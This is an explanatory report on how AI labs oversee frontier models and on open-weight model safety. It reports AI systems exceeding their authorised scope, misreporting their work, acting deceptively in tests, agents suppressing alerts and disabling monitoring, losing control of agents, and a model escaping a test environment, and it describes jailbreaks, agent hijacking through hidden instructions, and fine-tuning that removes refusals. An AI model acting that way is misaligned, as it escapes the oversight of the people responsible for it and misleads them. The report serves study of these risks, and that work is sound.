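OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Bell's *OpenAI fires researchers who 'mishandled sensitive information'* quotes Jain as saying that the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users accurately what work it had done. The model was also more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. The thresholds in OpenAI's framework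 concern biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, so neither of the faults Jain named would have crossed one on its own. Somebody at OpenAI seems to have used judgement to hold the model back, since the thresholds alone didn't require it.

OpenAI hasn't said who made these decisions. Its statements about the pauses and the shelved model use "we", and Jain explained the last decision without claiming to have made it. Under the framework, the company's leadership makes release decisions unless the board or its committee steps in, so most likely executives decided on the advice of safety staff. The committee may still have influenced them without voting, since executives might cancel a launch they expect it to block. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the dates of the advisory group's recommendation and of any committee vote, which would hardly help an attacker.

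The decisions also made some commercial sense. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had a business reason to hold back GPT-6.1. It was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because Astra was using so much. A company in that position loses less by delaying another model. Shelving GPT-6.1 protected the people who would have used it, but work on stronger models continued. According to Reporter.gr's account of the Wall Street Journal's report, OpenAI planned to turn to the safety of later models, which it expected to be even more capable.

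Public evidence is better on who can now halt an individual experiment. Under OpenAI's August rules, the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical boundary. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company has since built a system called Control Room that can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds. Ordinary staff can therefore stop a suspicious run without going through a committee, but this power doesn't extend to a launch that executives want.

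### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic initially said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (19 August 2026). On 31 August, after its own models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks.

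The company later delayed pre-training new frontier models by six weeks. It said it made the decision independently of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's summary of a TechCrunch report (2026). The delay may have given safety staff more time, but it isn't evidence that they asked for it.

Anthropic's policy gives decisions about development to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, so they probably approved both delays. No public account names them as the approvers or mentions a vote by the board or the trust. Outsiders also can't see which environments Anthropic paused or what its staff changed before restarting them.

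### Can a company oversee itself?

The OpenAI board's vote in 2023 is the only one of these cases in which outsiders can establish that a supervisory body overruled management, and management prevailed within a week. Labs have shown real restraint since then, but as far as anyone can tell, it came from executives. Critics of internal oversight think this pattern is to be expected, for reasons that have little to do with the honesty of the people involved.

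One reason is that an oversight body depends for information largely on the staff and managers whose work it reviews, and they may not know everything. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A committee could receive an accurate summary of the alerts and still miss the worst incident if that incident never set off one.

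Companies can also replace critics. The directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had set out their concerns in a letter to board members and the company's safety committees. Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*, citing CNBC, reports that they asked OpenAI to suspend work on models that would be harder to monitor and supervise. OpenAI said that it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, that their safety concerns played no part, and that it agreed with the letter's basic principle. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell whether the safety concerns played a part. The researchers posted the letter on X, but it isn't known whether any committee answered it.

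The remaining reason is competition. InfoCom reports OpenAI's complaint that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, which it accepted without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of coordinating a pause with rivals, though Siddiqui notes that agreement may be hard to reach. A better committee can't solve this problem, unlike the other two. Even directors with perfect information and complete job security would have to ask whether stopping their own company would make the world safer or merely give another company the lead. In its revised policy, Anthropic answered that question in a way that lets it continue, and an entirely independent board might have given the same answer.

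Defenders of internal oversight reply that nobody else can act in time. OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to judge an alert, and no regulator could gather the relevant people that quickly, let alone the evidence. California, for example, sued four months after the Hugging Face attack. Insiders also know which test results are misleading and which experiment to stop first. Outside testers have often seen a model only shortly before its release.

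This reply is convincing about stopping an experiment but weaker about restarting it. The pause after the 20 September incident lasted 11 days, until 1 October, long enough for an outsider to read the case for resuming and write a response. The company seems to accept that this case should exist in writing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It describes a full safety case, of the kind other safety-critical industries use, as a goal. Staff could keep the power to stop a run at once, but an independent reader would have to see the document before the run resumed. This would slow the company somewhat, but only at a point where it can tolerate delay.

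### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators have begun to get more of the access once limited to insiders. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this access. Tests on a finished model could not have caught the July Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every use and how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to do this work itself, but the attack closely fits its argument.

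In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company laptops, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in an intermediate tier receive more information than SecureBio and can publish without permission.

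In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and set its own priorities within agreed limits. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
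|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo may publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
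| Removing material from reports | Anthropic can require it only in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Commenting on removals | METR can say whether they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

The rule about conversations with staff may matter most. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a manager ignored a warning, with no document to support the account. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say only that the company declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, though that is still more than the public would otherwise learn. A METR researcher at Anthropic would face fewer obstacles if the story fell outside the protected categories.

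Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's agreements but says they fall short of Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. These ties make Goodfire a poor substitute for an auditor, though they don't make its work less useful for finding faults in a model.

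The teams are also small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, says that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time trying to keep up with its documents. He objects to Anthropic's comparison with bank supervision, since large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice. John Strand, who owns another security firm, calls the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for. Krell is probably right about the scale, but six people who choose carefully what to read could still find something that a committee never hears about. They can publish what they find, though the announced terms don't let them delay a launch.

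### The accord, state audits and the lawsuit

The labs are opening up partly for political reasons. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements as a response to political pressure, whereas Mowshowitz says nobody forced OpenAI to sign them. OpenAI connects them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

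The committee would add little at OpenAI, which already has one. It could change more at Meta, where a single executive approves releases, but Mark Zuckerberg would still have the votes to control who sat on Meta's board. The auditor requirement is likely to matter more, if the company can't choose a friendly one.

State governments have taken up the same two ideas. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of frontier developers, and California's approach includes a registry of auditors. An annual audit can establish whether a company followed its rules, and managers may be more careful if they know someone will check. But the audit would usually come too late to affect a launch. For example, OpenAI first suspected on 7 August that Astra was Critical, and declared it safe enough to release 25 days later.

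A registry of auditors could exclude firms that lack the expertise or depend on a lab for most of their income, but a company might still pick the most lenient auditor on the list. The company would have less influence over the result if the state assigned the auditor or an independent fund paid for the audit. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for stronger public institutions that could evaluate models before release. Those evaluations would be well timed, but they would do less about dangers that arise during training.

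California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 without waiting for the audits, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state seeks civil penalties and a court order changing how OpenAI works. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that it told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has found, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports.

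According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state is right, even an outside official with legal powers has struggled to get the kind of information that METR's six researchers at Anthropic can look up themselves.

The suit names both OpenAI's business and the OpenAI Foundation, whose board includes the Safety and Security Committee. If the case reaches compulsory disclosure, the state could ask for the committee's minutes, which might show what its members knew before July and whether they tried to stop a test or a launch.

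## Testing and documentation of openly released models

A company can't withdraw a model's weights once it has published them, so only tests run before release can change its decision to publish. Most open developers upload their weights to Hugging Face with a model card. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025), presented at the AAAI/ACM conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, measured how many of these cards mention evaluations or risks.

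### Model cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosted 700,072 projects on 15 June 2024. Chakraborti and colleagues left out those with private files or histories and kept the 456,545 models that looked ready to use, for example because the page had usage instructions or a label for the model's task.

To read that many model cards, the researchers used a Hugging Face program that checks whether the developer has filled in particular sections. They removed placeholder text such as "More information needed", which some training software inserts automatically, and counted a model without a card as reporting nothing. About 15.9% of the models had any information on evaluation, and 2.2% had any on risks, limitations or biases. About 0.1% had both, along with an estimate of carbon emissions.

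One sentence about bias counted as much as ten pages of test results, and a risk assessment that appeared only in a separate technical paper didn't count at all. The sample also represents hobbyists better than companies such as DeepSeek. Individuals had contributed 87.6% of the models, many of which were adaptations of someone else's work, and only 5.5% had gone into any application. The data predate DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

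Chakraborti and colleagues also examined 7,092 models whose size and training data were public. (Their abstract gives 7,902, apparently a slip.) Documentation was more common in this group, with 23.2% of the cards including an evaluation and 7.9% covering risks. Models with more likes were somewhat more likely to have a section on risks, even after the researchers controlled for size, age and the developer's team. But the effect was small, and it was statistically significant only after they adjusted the scale on which they measured likes. The number of applications built on a model made no detectable difference.

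Evaluation was a much better predictor. Cards that included an evaluation had about two and a half times the odds of also covering risks. Models that scored higher in competition seemed less likely to cover them. Among 789 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked language models by their average score on six tests, 8.7% of the cards covered risks, and an increase of one standard deviation in a model's score was associated with 53% lower odds. Companies on the leaderboard were also less likely to document risks than otherwise similar developers, although there was no clear difference in the larger group of 7,092. Only about 69 of the leaderboard models had a risk section, so the result for companies may depend on a handful of them. Still, it doesn't fit the idea that companies document their models more carefully than volunteers do.

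### OpenAI's gpt-oss

The average upload says little about the few open developers whose models come close to the frontier. OpenAI is an unusual member of that group because it already had a safety framework and safety staff when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. It had put off the release in July to do more safety testing, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

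In the main test, a worst-case study, OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to carry out malicious tasks and measured how dangerous the result was. It concluded that the model did not pose "substantially" greater danger than other existing models, open or closed, and released it. This is the right kind of test for open weights because a determined attacker can also retrain the model, so the ordinary version's refusals are little evidence of what the attacker could get from it.

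Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI made the decision without external oversight and by comparison with a moving target. The second objection is stronger because it would apply even if an outsider had made the comparison. If each of ten successive releases were 5% more dangerous than the best model already available, the models on offer would end up 63% more dangerous, although nobody would have called any single step substantial. The defence of OpenAI's approach is that withholding a model does little good if people can download something similar elsewhere. That is true of each release taken alone, so the same defence can justify every step while the danger accumulates.

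Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. They may have judged privately that their models were safe.

### Z.ai, DeepSeek, Mistral and Ai2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without a safety framework. But on 14 August it warned that the next version, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai used the time to evaluate the model's safety with vetted security partners, and it published the model's scores on two cyber benchmarks.

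Z.ai's delay in releasing the weights gave organisations some time to repair the flaws it had told them about. The delay offered little protection against flaws nobody had found, and once it ended, anyone, including attackers, could download the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their most cyber-capable models, and they can keep that requirement indefinitely.

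DeepSeek published conditions for future releases on 3 December 2026. When the Future of Life Institute graded companies in the summer, DeepSeek had no public framework. The new document is a summary of its policy on systemic risk, according to IT Home's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026). It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. DeepSeek will assign each model a level in each area, which Inc. Russia describes as follows:

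- **L1:** The model is weaker than the best open models in that area. DeepSeek can publish the weights after its standard checks.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the best open models but trails the best closed ones. It needs a further risk assessment and approval from an internal ethics committee, and DeepSeek may release it in stages.
- **L3:** The model matches or beats the best closed models. DeepSeek must show an adequate margin of safety, or else delay the weights, substitute another version or limit some abilities.

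DeepSeek will decide separately whether to offer a model on its own service and whether to publish the weights. It will test models it may release for download with the service's protections switched off, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). This is sensible because those protections aren't included with the weights. But the test is milder than OpenAI's, because switching off an external filter leaves the model's trained refusals in place.

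Another problem is that the levels shift as open models improve. A model slightly weaker than the best open model is at L1, however dangerous that best model has become. The policy came too late for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) lists the model's October update among recent open releases.

Mistral opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month. According to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, the company would release them once security tests were complete. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral published the weights on 29 October, after three more weeks of training had raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence.

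A preview is useful for safety because outsiders can test the model while the developer can still withhold the weights. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested the preview's cyber abilities, but the version people later downloaded had more training, which improved those abilities.

| Developer | Checks before the weights come out | Who else takes part | What the developer has published |
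|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (gpt-oss) | A delay for more testing, and a worst-case study | OpenAI decided without external oversight | Its conclusion about the added danger |
| Z.ai (GLM-5.3) | A two-week delay to test and strengthen controls | Vetted security partners | Scores on two cyber benchmarks |
| DeepSeek (future models) | Tests in four risk areas with service protections off | An internal ethics committee, at L2 | A summary of its policy |
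| Mistral (Large 4) | Security tests during a three-week preview | Artificial Analysis, which tested capability | Benchmark scores, with a claim of high safety scores |

Ai2's Olmo models don't fit this table well. Their training data are public, so researchers can look for and count the examples that teach a model to refuse, and see what they cover. For the other four developers, outsiders mostly have to infer the alignment training from a model's behaviour. Access to the data doesn't replace a risk assessment, since somebody still has to study it and decide whether the model is safe to publish. But Olmo models are usually well behind the frontier, so a missing test for weapons or cyberattacks is less worrying than it would be for GLM-5.3.

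### Two outside assessments of GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 has had more public scrutiny than most open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

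For the *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the model's weights and ran them on their own servers. They gave the model 30 openly malicious cyber requests, both directly and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests either way, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed.

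CAISI then gave the model ten tasks that involved building a working exploit for a known software flaw, with up to 300 turns for each, and it never refused. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the US models.

The two assessments conflict less than they seem to. CAISI's 30 requests stated a criminal or unauthorised aim, whereas SaferAI's tasks were probably closer to requests to build an exploit, which look a lot like a security engineer's ordinary work. If so, GLM-5.2 refuses people who state a harmful aim but helps those who describe only the technical task, as a sensible attacker would.

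GLM-5.2 did better when the user was the victim. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to get a model working for someone else to follow them. CAISI tried the best of 31 public attacks in each of its scenarios, and none succeeded. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open models but not as long as the US closed ones. A company that had ignored safety altogether would have been unlikely to get this result.

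CAISI tested the US models with their filters on, as ordinary customers get them, and GLM-5.2 as bare weights. This is a fair test of what help the public can get from each, but it doesn't isolate the quality of the alignment training. Z.ai may run filters on its own service, which CAISI didn't test. The US models included Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both closed, while the Chinese models were open, so the effect of openness is hard to separate from that of the country.

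A model's abilities matter as much as its refusals. On the full exploit benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5 with their outside filters disabled. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security company Irregular, found that GLM-5.2 had comparable technical depth on short tasks but solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of long attack chains, on which GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better. GLM-5.2 was therefore more compliant with attackers but less capable. This is limited reassurance, because CAISI rated its cyber abilities as equal to those of Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier.

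Both testers have an interest in the results. CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China in AI and has restricted DeepSeek in federal civilian procurement. But CAISI also called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model at its release and reproduced two of Z.ai's benchmark results. It also used a prompt from Z.ai that raised the model's mathematics scores by 5–10%, which testers who wanted to make the model look bad would have skipped.

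Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", and SaferAI's findings support his case. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, has the opposite interest. He says his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, and that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

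### The Anti-Defamation League's guardrail scores

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, tested for more ordinary kinds of harm. Its study *The Safety Divide* put ten prompts to 17 open models, ten times each, for a total of 1,700 responses. The prompts included requests for Holocaust denial, instructions for explosives, and the addresses of synagogues in an Ohio city and the nearest gun shops. The synagogue prompt produced harmful responses 44% of the time, and a prompt about untraceable guns and silencers 68% of the time. Most of the addresses were wrong, which reduces the immediate danger but is not evidence that the safeguards worked.

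ADL combined three rates into a guardrail score between 0 and 1: how often a model refused (R), how often it evaded its own rules with a phrase such as "for educational purposes only" (E), and how often it produced harmful content (H). In simplified notation, with weights *a* and *b* that vary by prompt, the score is

*a*R + *b*(1 − E) + (1 − *a* − *b*)(1 − H).

A model that refuses everything has R = 1 and E = H = 0, so it scores a perfect 1. A model that answers every prompt harmlessly, perhaps by explaining why a conspiracy theory is false, has R = 0 and can score at most 1 − *a*, which would be 0.6 if *a* were 0.4. The formula rewards refusal even where a good answer would be better, although ADL gave refusal less weight for some prompts.

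| Model | Weights | Guardrail score |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 0.94 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | Open | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 0.75 |
| Gemma-3 (Google) | Open | 0.57 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored highest because it refused nearly everything, so ADL left it out of most of its results. GPT-5 scored well below its predecessor, GPT-4o, and below Phi-4. ADL thinks this may be partly because OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give partial, safe answers where GPT-4o would have refused. But ADL also classed 26% of GPT-5's responses as harmful, compared with none of GPT-4o's. It detected harm partly by searching for words such as "racist" and "weapon", which can also appear in an answer that condemns racism. Researchers also reviewed responses by hand, though ADL accepts that they may have misclassified some.

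ADL concludes that open models fall short of closed ones and calls for audits and strict controls on government use. Its data support a narrower claim, because it compared 17 open models, some very small, with only two closed models from one company. Those two differed from each other by more than GPT-4o did from Phi-4, an open model. The smallest DeepSeek model refused least often, but some of its answers were partly nonsense. ADL describes the work as an exploratory case study that others can't fully reproduce.

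### Closed models with weak safeguards

Other tests have found serious weaknesses in closed models. According to The Next Web, the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google and xAI can at least block a jailbreak for all their users once they know about it.

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (Ma et al., 2026) compared closed models with Alibaba's open Qwen3-VL. According to the project page, GPT-5.2 gave safe responses an average of 91.59% of the time on standard safety benchmarks, and Gemini 3 Pro 88.06%. All the models were highly vulnerable under adversarial testing, in which the researchers tried to defeat the safeguards. A good score on the standard benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how any of these models, open or closed, will respond to someone trying to misuse it.

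The clearest counterexample is a cyber benchmark in which a model must complete a security task from start to finish. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports Artificial Analysis's results. GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%, and both declined some tasks. Astra had the highest score of the seven listed models on another cyber test, so its zero probably wasn't due to inability. Mistral's preview scored 82%, but two closed models also scored high, with xAI's Grok 4.7 at 74% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at 78%. OpenAI sells one model that refuses these tasks and another that performs most of them, so keeping the weights private doesn't determine how a model behaves.

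A high score on such a test isn't necessarily a safety failure. Mistral argues that defenders often have to prove that a flaw is real, and that closed models' filters can block this work. It advertises that Large 4 solved 93% of the exercises in another security benchmark, on which Astra and Opus 5.5 scored near zero because of refusals. Mistral's permissiveness about cyber work therefore looks deliberate. Outsiders can still disagree with this choice, since an attacker who downloads the weights gets the same help as a defender.

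### Missing tests and missing reports

A model card with no safety results could mean that nobody tested the model or that someone tested it and kept the results private. The difference matters because a company that has tested its model can publish the results immediately, while one that hasn't must first find people able to test it.

Most of the evidence suggests that the large Chinese developers run tests they don't report. Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many of them withhold details of their internal safety tests. Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on cyber abilities, agent hijacking or safeguards, yet CAISI found that the model refused openly malicious requests and resisted every public hijacking attack. Z.ai very likely trained it to do so, and a company that trains a model to refuse will normally check whether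 the training worked. Z.ai may not have checked much else. The model's unrestricted help with exploits could mean that Z.ai never tested for it, or that it knew and didn't mind.

More of these companies now make safety changes before release. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models, and that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without its weights. Tencent almost certainly had to measure these abilities in some way to reduce them. Outside testers have also found problems that a developer might have missed or not disclosed. For instance, Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute.

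Probably nobody tested most of the 456,545 models on Hugging Face for serious risks. Individuals uploaded most of them, usually without contributions from anyone else, and a thorough risk assessment takes several kinds of expertise. Chakraborti and colleagues can't confirm this from the model cards. One kind of test also can't stand in for another, since all the leaderboard models had been through six benchmarks and more than 90% of their cards still had nothing about risks.

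Even a developer that wants to report its findings may lose control of them. Z.ai published a list of security flaws that GLM-5.3 had identified, and said it included only flaws already public. It later removed the list from its website, according to Colville, and now says future findings will appear in state vulnerability databases.

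## Behavioural constraints in community-modified models

A developer's safety test results may not apply to versions of its model that other people have modified. Refusals are learned behaviour, stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so retraining those weights may weaken the refusals. A community-modified model keeps its original limits only if the person who changed it preserved them, deliberately or by chance.

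### Retraining for harmless purposes

People often weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a clinical assistant made by retraining a small Llama model on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The original model refused 87.0% of a standard set of harmful prompts and the assistant refused 57.5%, so the share not refused more than tripled. The assistant's score on medical exam questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a hospital that checked only its medical knowledge would have missed the weaker refusals.

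*DataShield* (2026), a study of retraining on harmless data, found that retrained models still recognise harmful requests but become more likely to answer requests in general. That is plausible for the clinical assistant, because its training consultations with a helpful doctor presumably contain few refusals.

Retraining a model even on school maths problems can make it less safe, according to the review of earlier experiments in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). In another experiment, retraining on general-purpose instructions made GPT-3.5 Turbo give more harmful answers. OpenAI never published that model's weights but let customers retrain it on its servers, so closed models can have this weakness too.

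Retraining is also common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of Hugging Face downloads to models retrained on worked examples, and another 16% to models with continued pre-training. Some of these models are probably developers' own chat versions, so the figures don't measure how many people use a model with weakened behavioural constraints.

A careful modifier can repair some of the damage. One automatic correction took 2.9 seconds and brought the clinical assistant's refusal rate back up to 72.0%. But in a separate run, an overly strong version of the same correction left the model with fewer refusals than before and much worse medical answers, so the modifier has to retest the model afterwards.

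### The survey of 8,608 repositories

Other publishers remove refusals on purpose and advertise it, which makes their models easier to find. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or model cards contained any of 18 terms, such as "uncensored", "unsafe" and "roleplay". After excluding image generators and other models that don't write text, 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts remained as of 9 September 2025, about 0.4% of the more than two million models on the site.

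One account hosted 18.5% of the repositories, and 20 accounts together hosted 54%. Downloads were more concentrated, with 60.6% going to the top five accounts and 85.8% to the top 20. (The abstract attributes the 60.6% figure to the top 5% of accounts, apparently by mistake.) The repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, compared with 38.4 million for one ordinary Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

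Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests, nearly all of them worded plainly, without any trick to get round a refusal. GPT-5 graded the answers, and in a sample of 300, its grades almost always matched Sokhansanj's on whether the model had complied. The modified models complied, fully or partly, with an average of 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified models.

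That gap is too wide to dismiss, but it isn't a before-and-after measurement, because several of the modified models were tested without an unmodified counterpart. One unmodified DeepSeek model already complied with 39% of the requests. For its tests, the survey also chose models that looked deliberately modified, so the 80.0% doesn't apply to all 8,608 repositories. Some of those may have been included only because their makers intended them for role play.

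The survey's "unsafe" requests included a phishing script aimed at elderly people and, because of Chinese content rules, a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. A reader in Taipei would be unlikely to consider the poem unsafe. But compliance with plainly harmful instructions rose from almost nothing to more than 75%, so the political requests don't explain the result.

Larger models weren't consistently more compliant than smaller ones. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a FAR.AI study, found that the difference in dangerous capability between models with safeguards and the same models without them grows with model size. The two findings are compatible because a small modified model can be as willing to answer as a large one but know less.

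### Makers, copies and users

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a larger survey by the AI security firm 10a Labs, helps explain the concentration. It covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and distinguishes between accounts that remove models' refusals and accounts that only repackage the modified models, usually by compressing them to run on a home computer. It found 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 copies per original.

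At least 1,055 accounts made the originals, and 61% of those accounts published only one. Three accounts hosted 52% of the copies. The largest of the three is also the biggest account in Sokhansanj's survey, so much of the concentration in that survey comes from copying. Closing a few large accounts would therefore remove many copies but few of the makers. The makers published about 89 originals a month until November 2025, when the work became much easier to automate, and about 338 a month afterwards.

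A keyword search can count too many models or too few. 10a Labs used a language model to check its 17,727 candidates and rejected about 30% as false positives. A search can also miss a model if its publisher leaves the model card blank or uses a name that no search term matches.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked for such unlabelled models by tracing how models are related. A model with an uninformative card is probably uncensored if it descends from an uncensored model or if its maker trained it on a dataset of harmful answers. Starting from 1,218 known examples, their program identified 11,598 uncensored models among 17,104. They tested 84 of the identified models at random and all were uncensored, which suggests an error rate below about 4%.

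Their total uses a broader definition than Sokhansanj's, so it doesn't correct that figure. It includes base models that never had alignment training, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, a company release with more than 19 million downloads. Nobody had removed that model's refusals. Both methods would tend to miss the clinical assistant, whose maker neither advertised the loss of refusals nor trained on harmful material. No survey of a public site can count modified models that people keep private.

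Download counts are an even weaker measure of use. Hugging Face counts a new download each time someone starts a new rented server, so one developer can account for hundreds of downloads. One download can also serve thousands of users if the model runs a chatbot. Sokhansanj had no download figures for 9.7% of the repositories, and other sites keep their own counts. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified had spread to at least one of five other platforms. None of these figures distinguishes harmless uses, such as writing a horror story, from harmful ones, such as writing a scam.

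### Reasons for wanting fewer refusals

Some publishers have no particular interest in uncensored models. One of the three largest distributors carries them only as part of a collection of more than 26,000 conversions. Other publishers modify models on commission, and at least one company paid for a modified Mistral model to offer through its own service.

The best evidence of why people use uncensored models is what they build with them. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that used or recommended an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, and security tools and document processing made up 16% each. The rest included erotic role play, storytelling and coding tools. 10a Labs classed 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious and 75% as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

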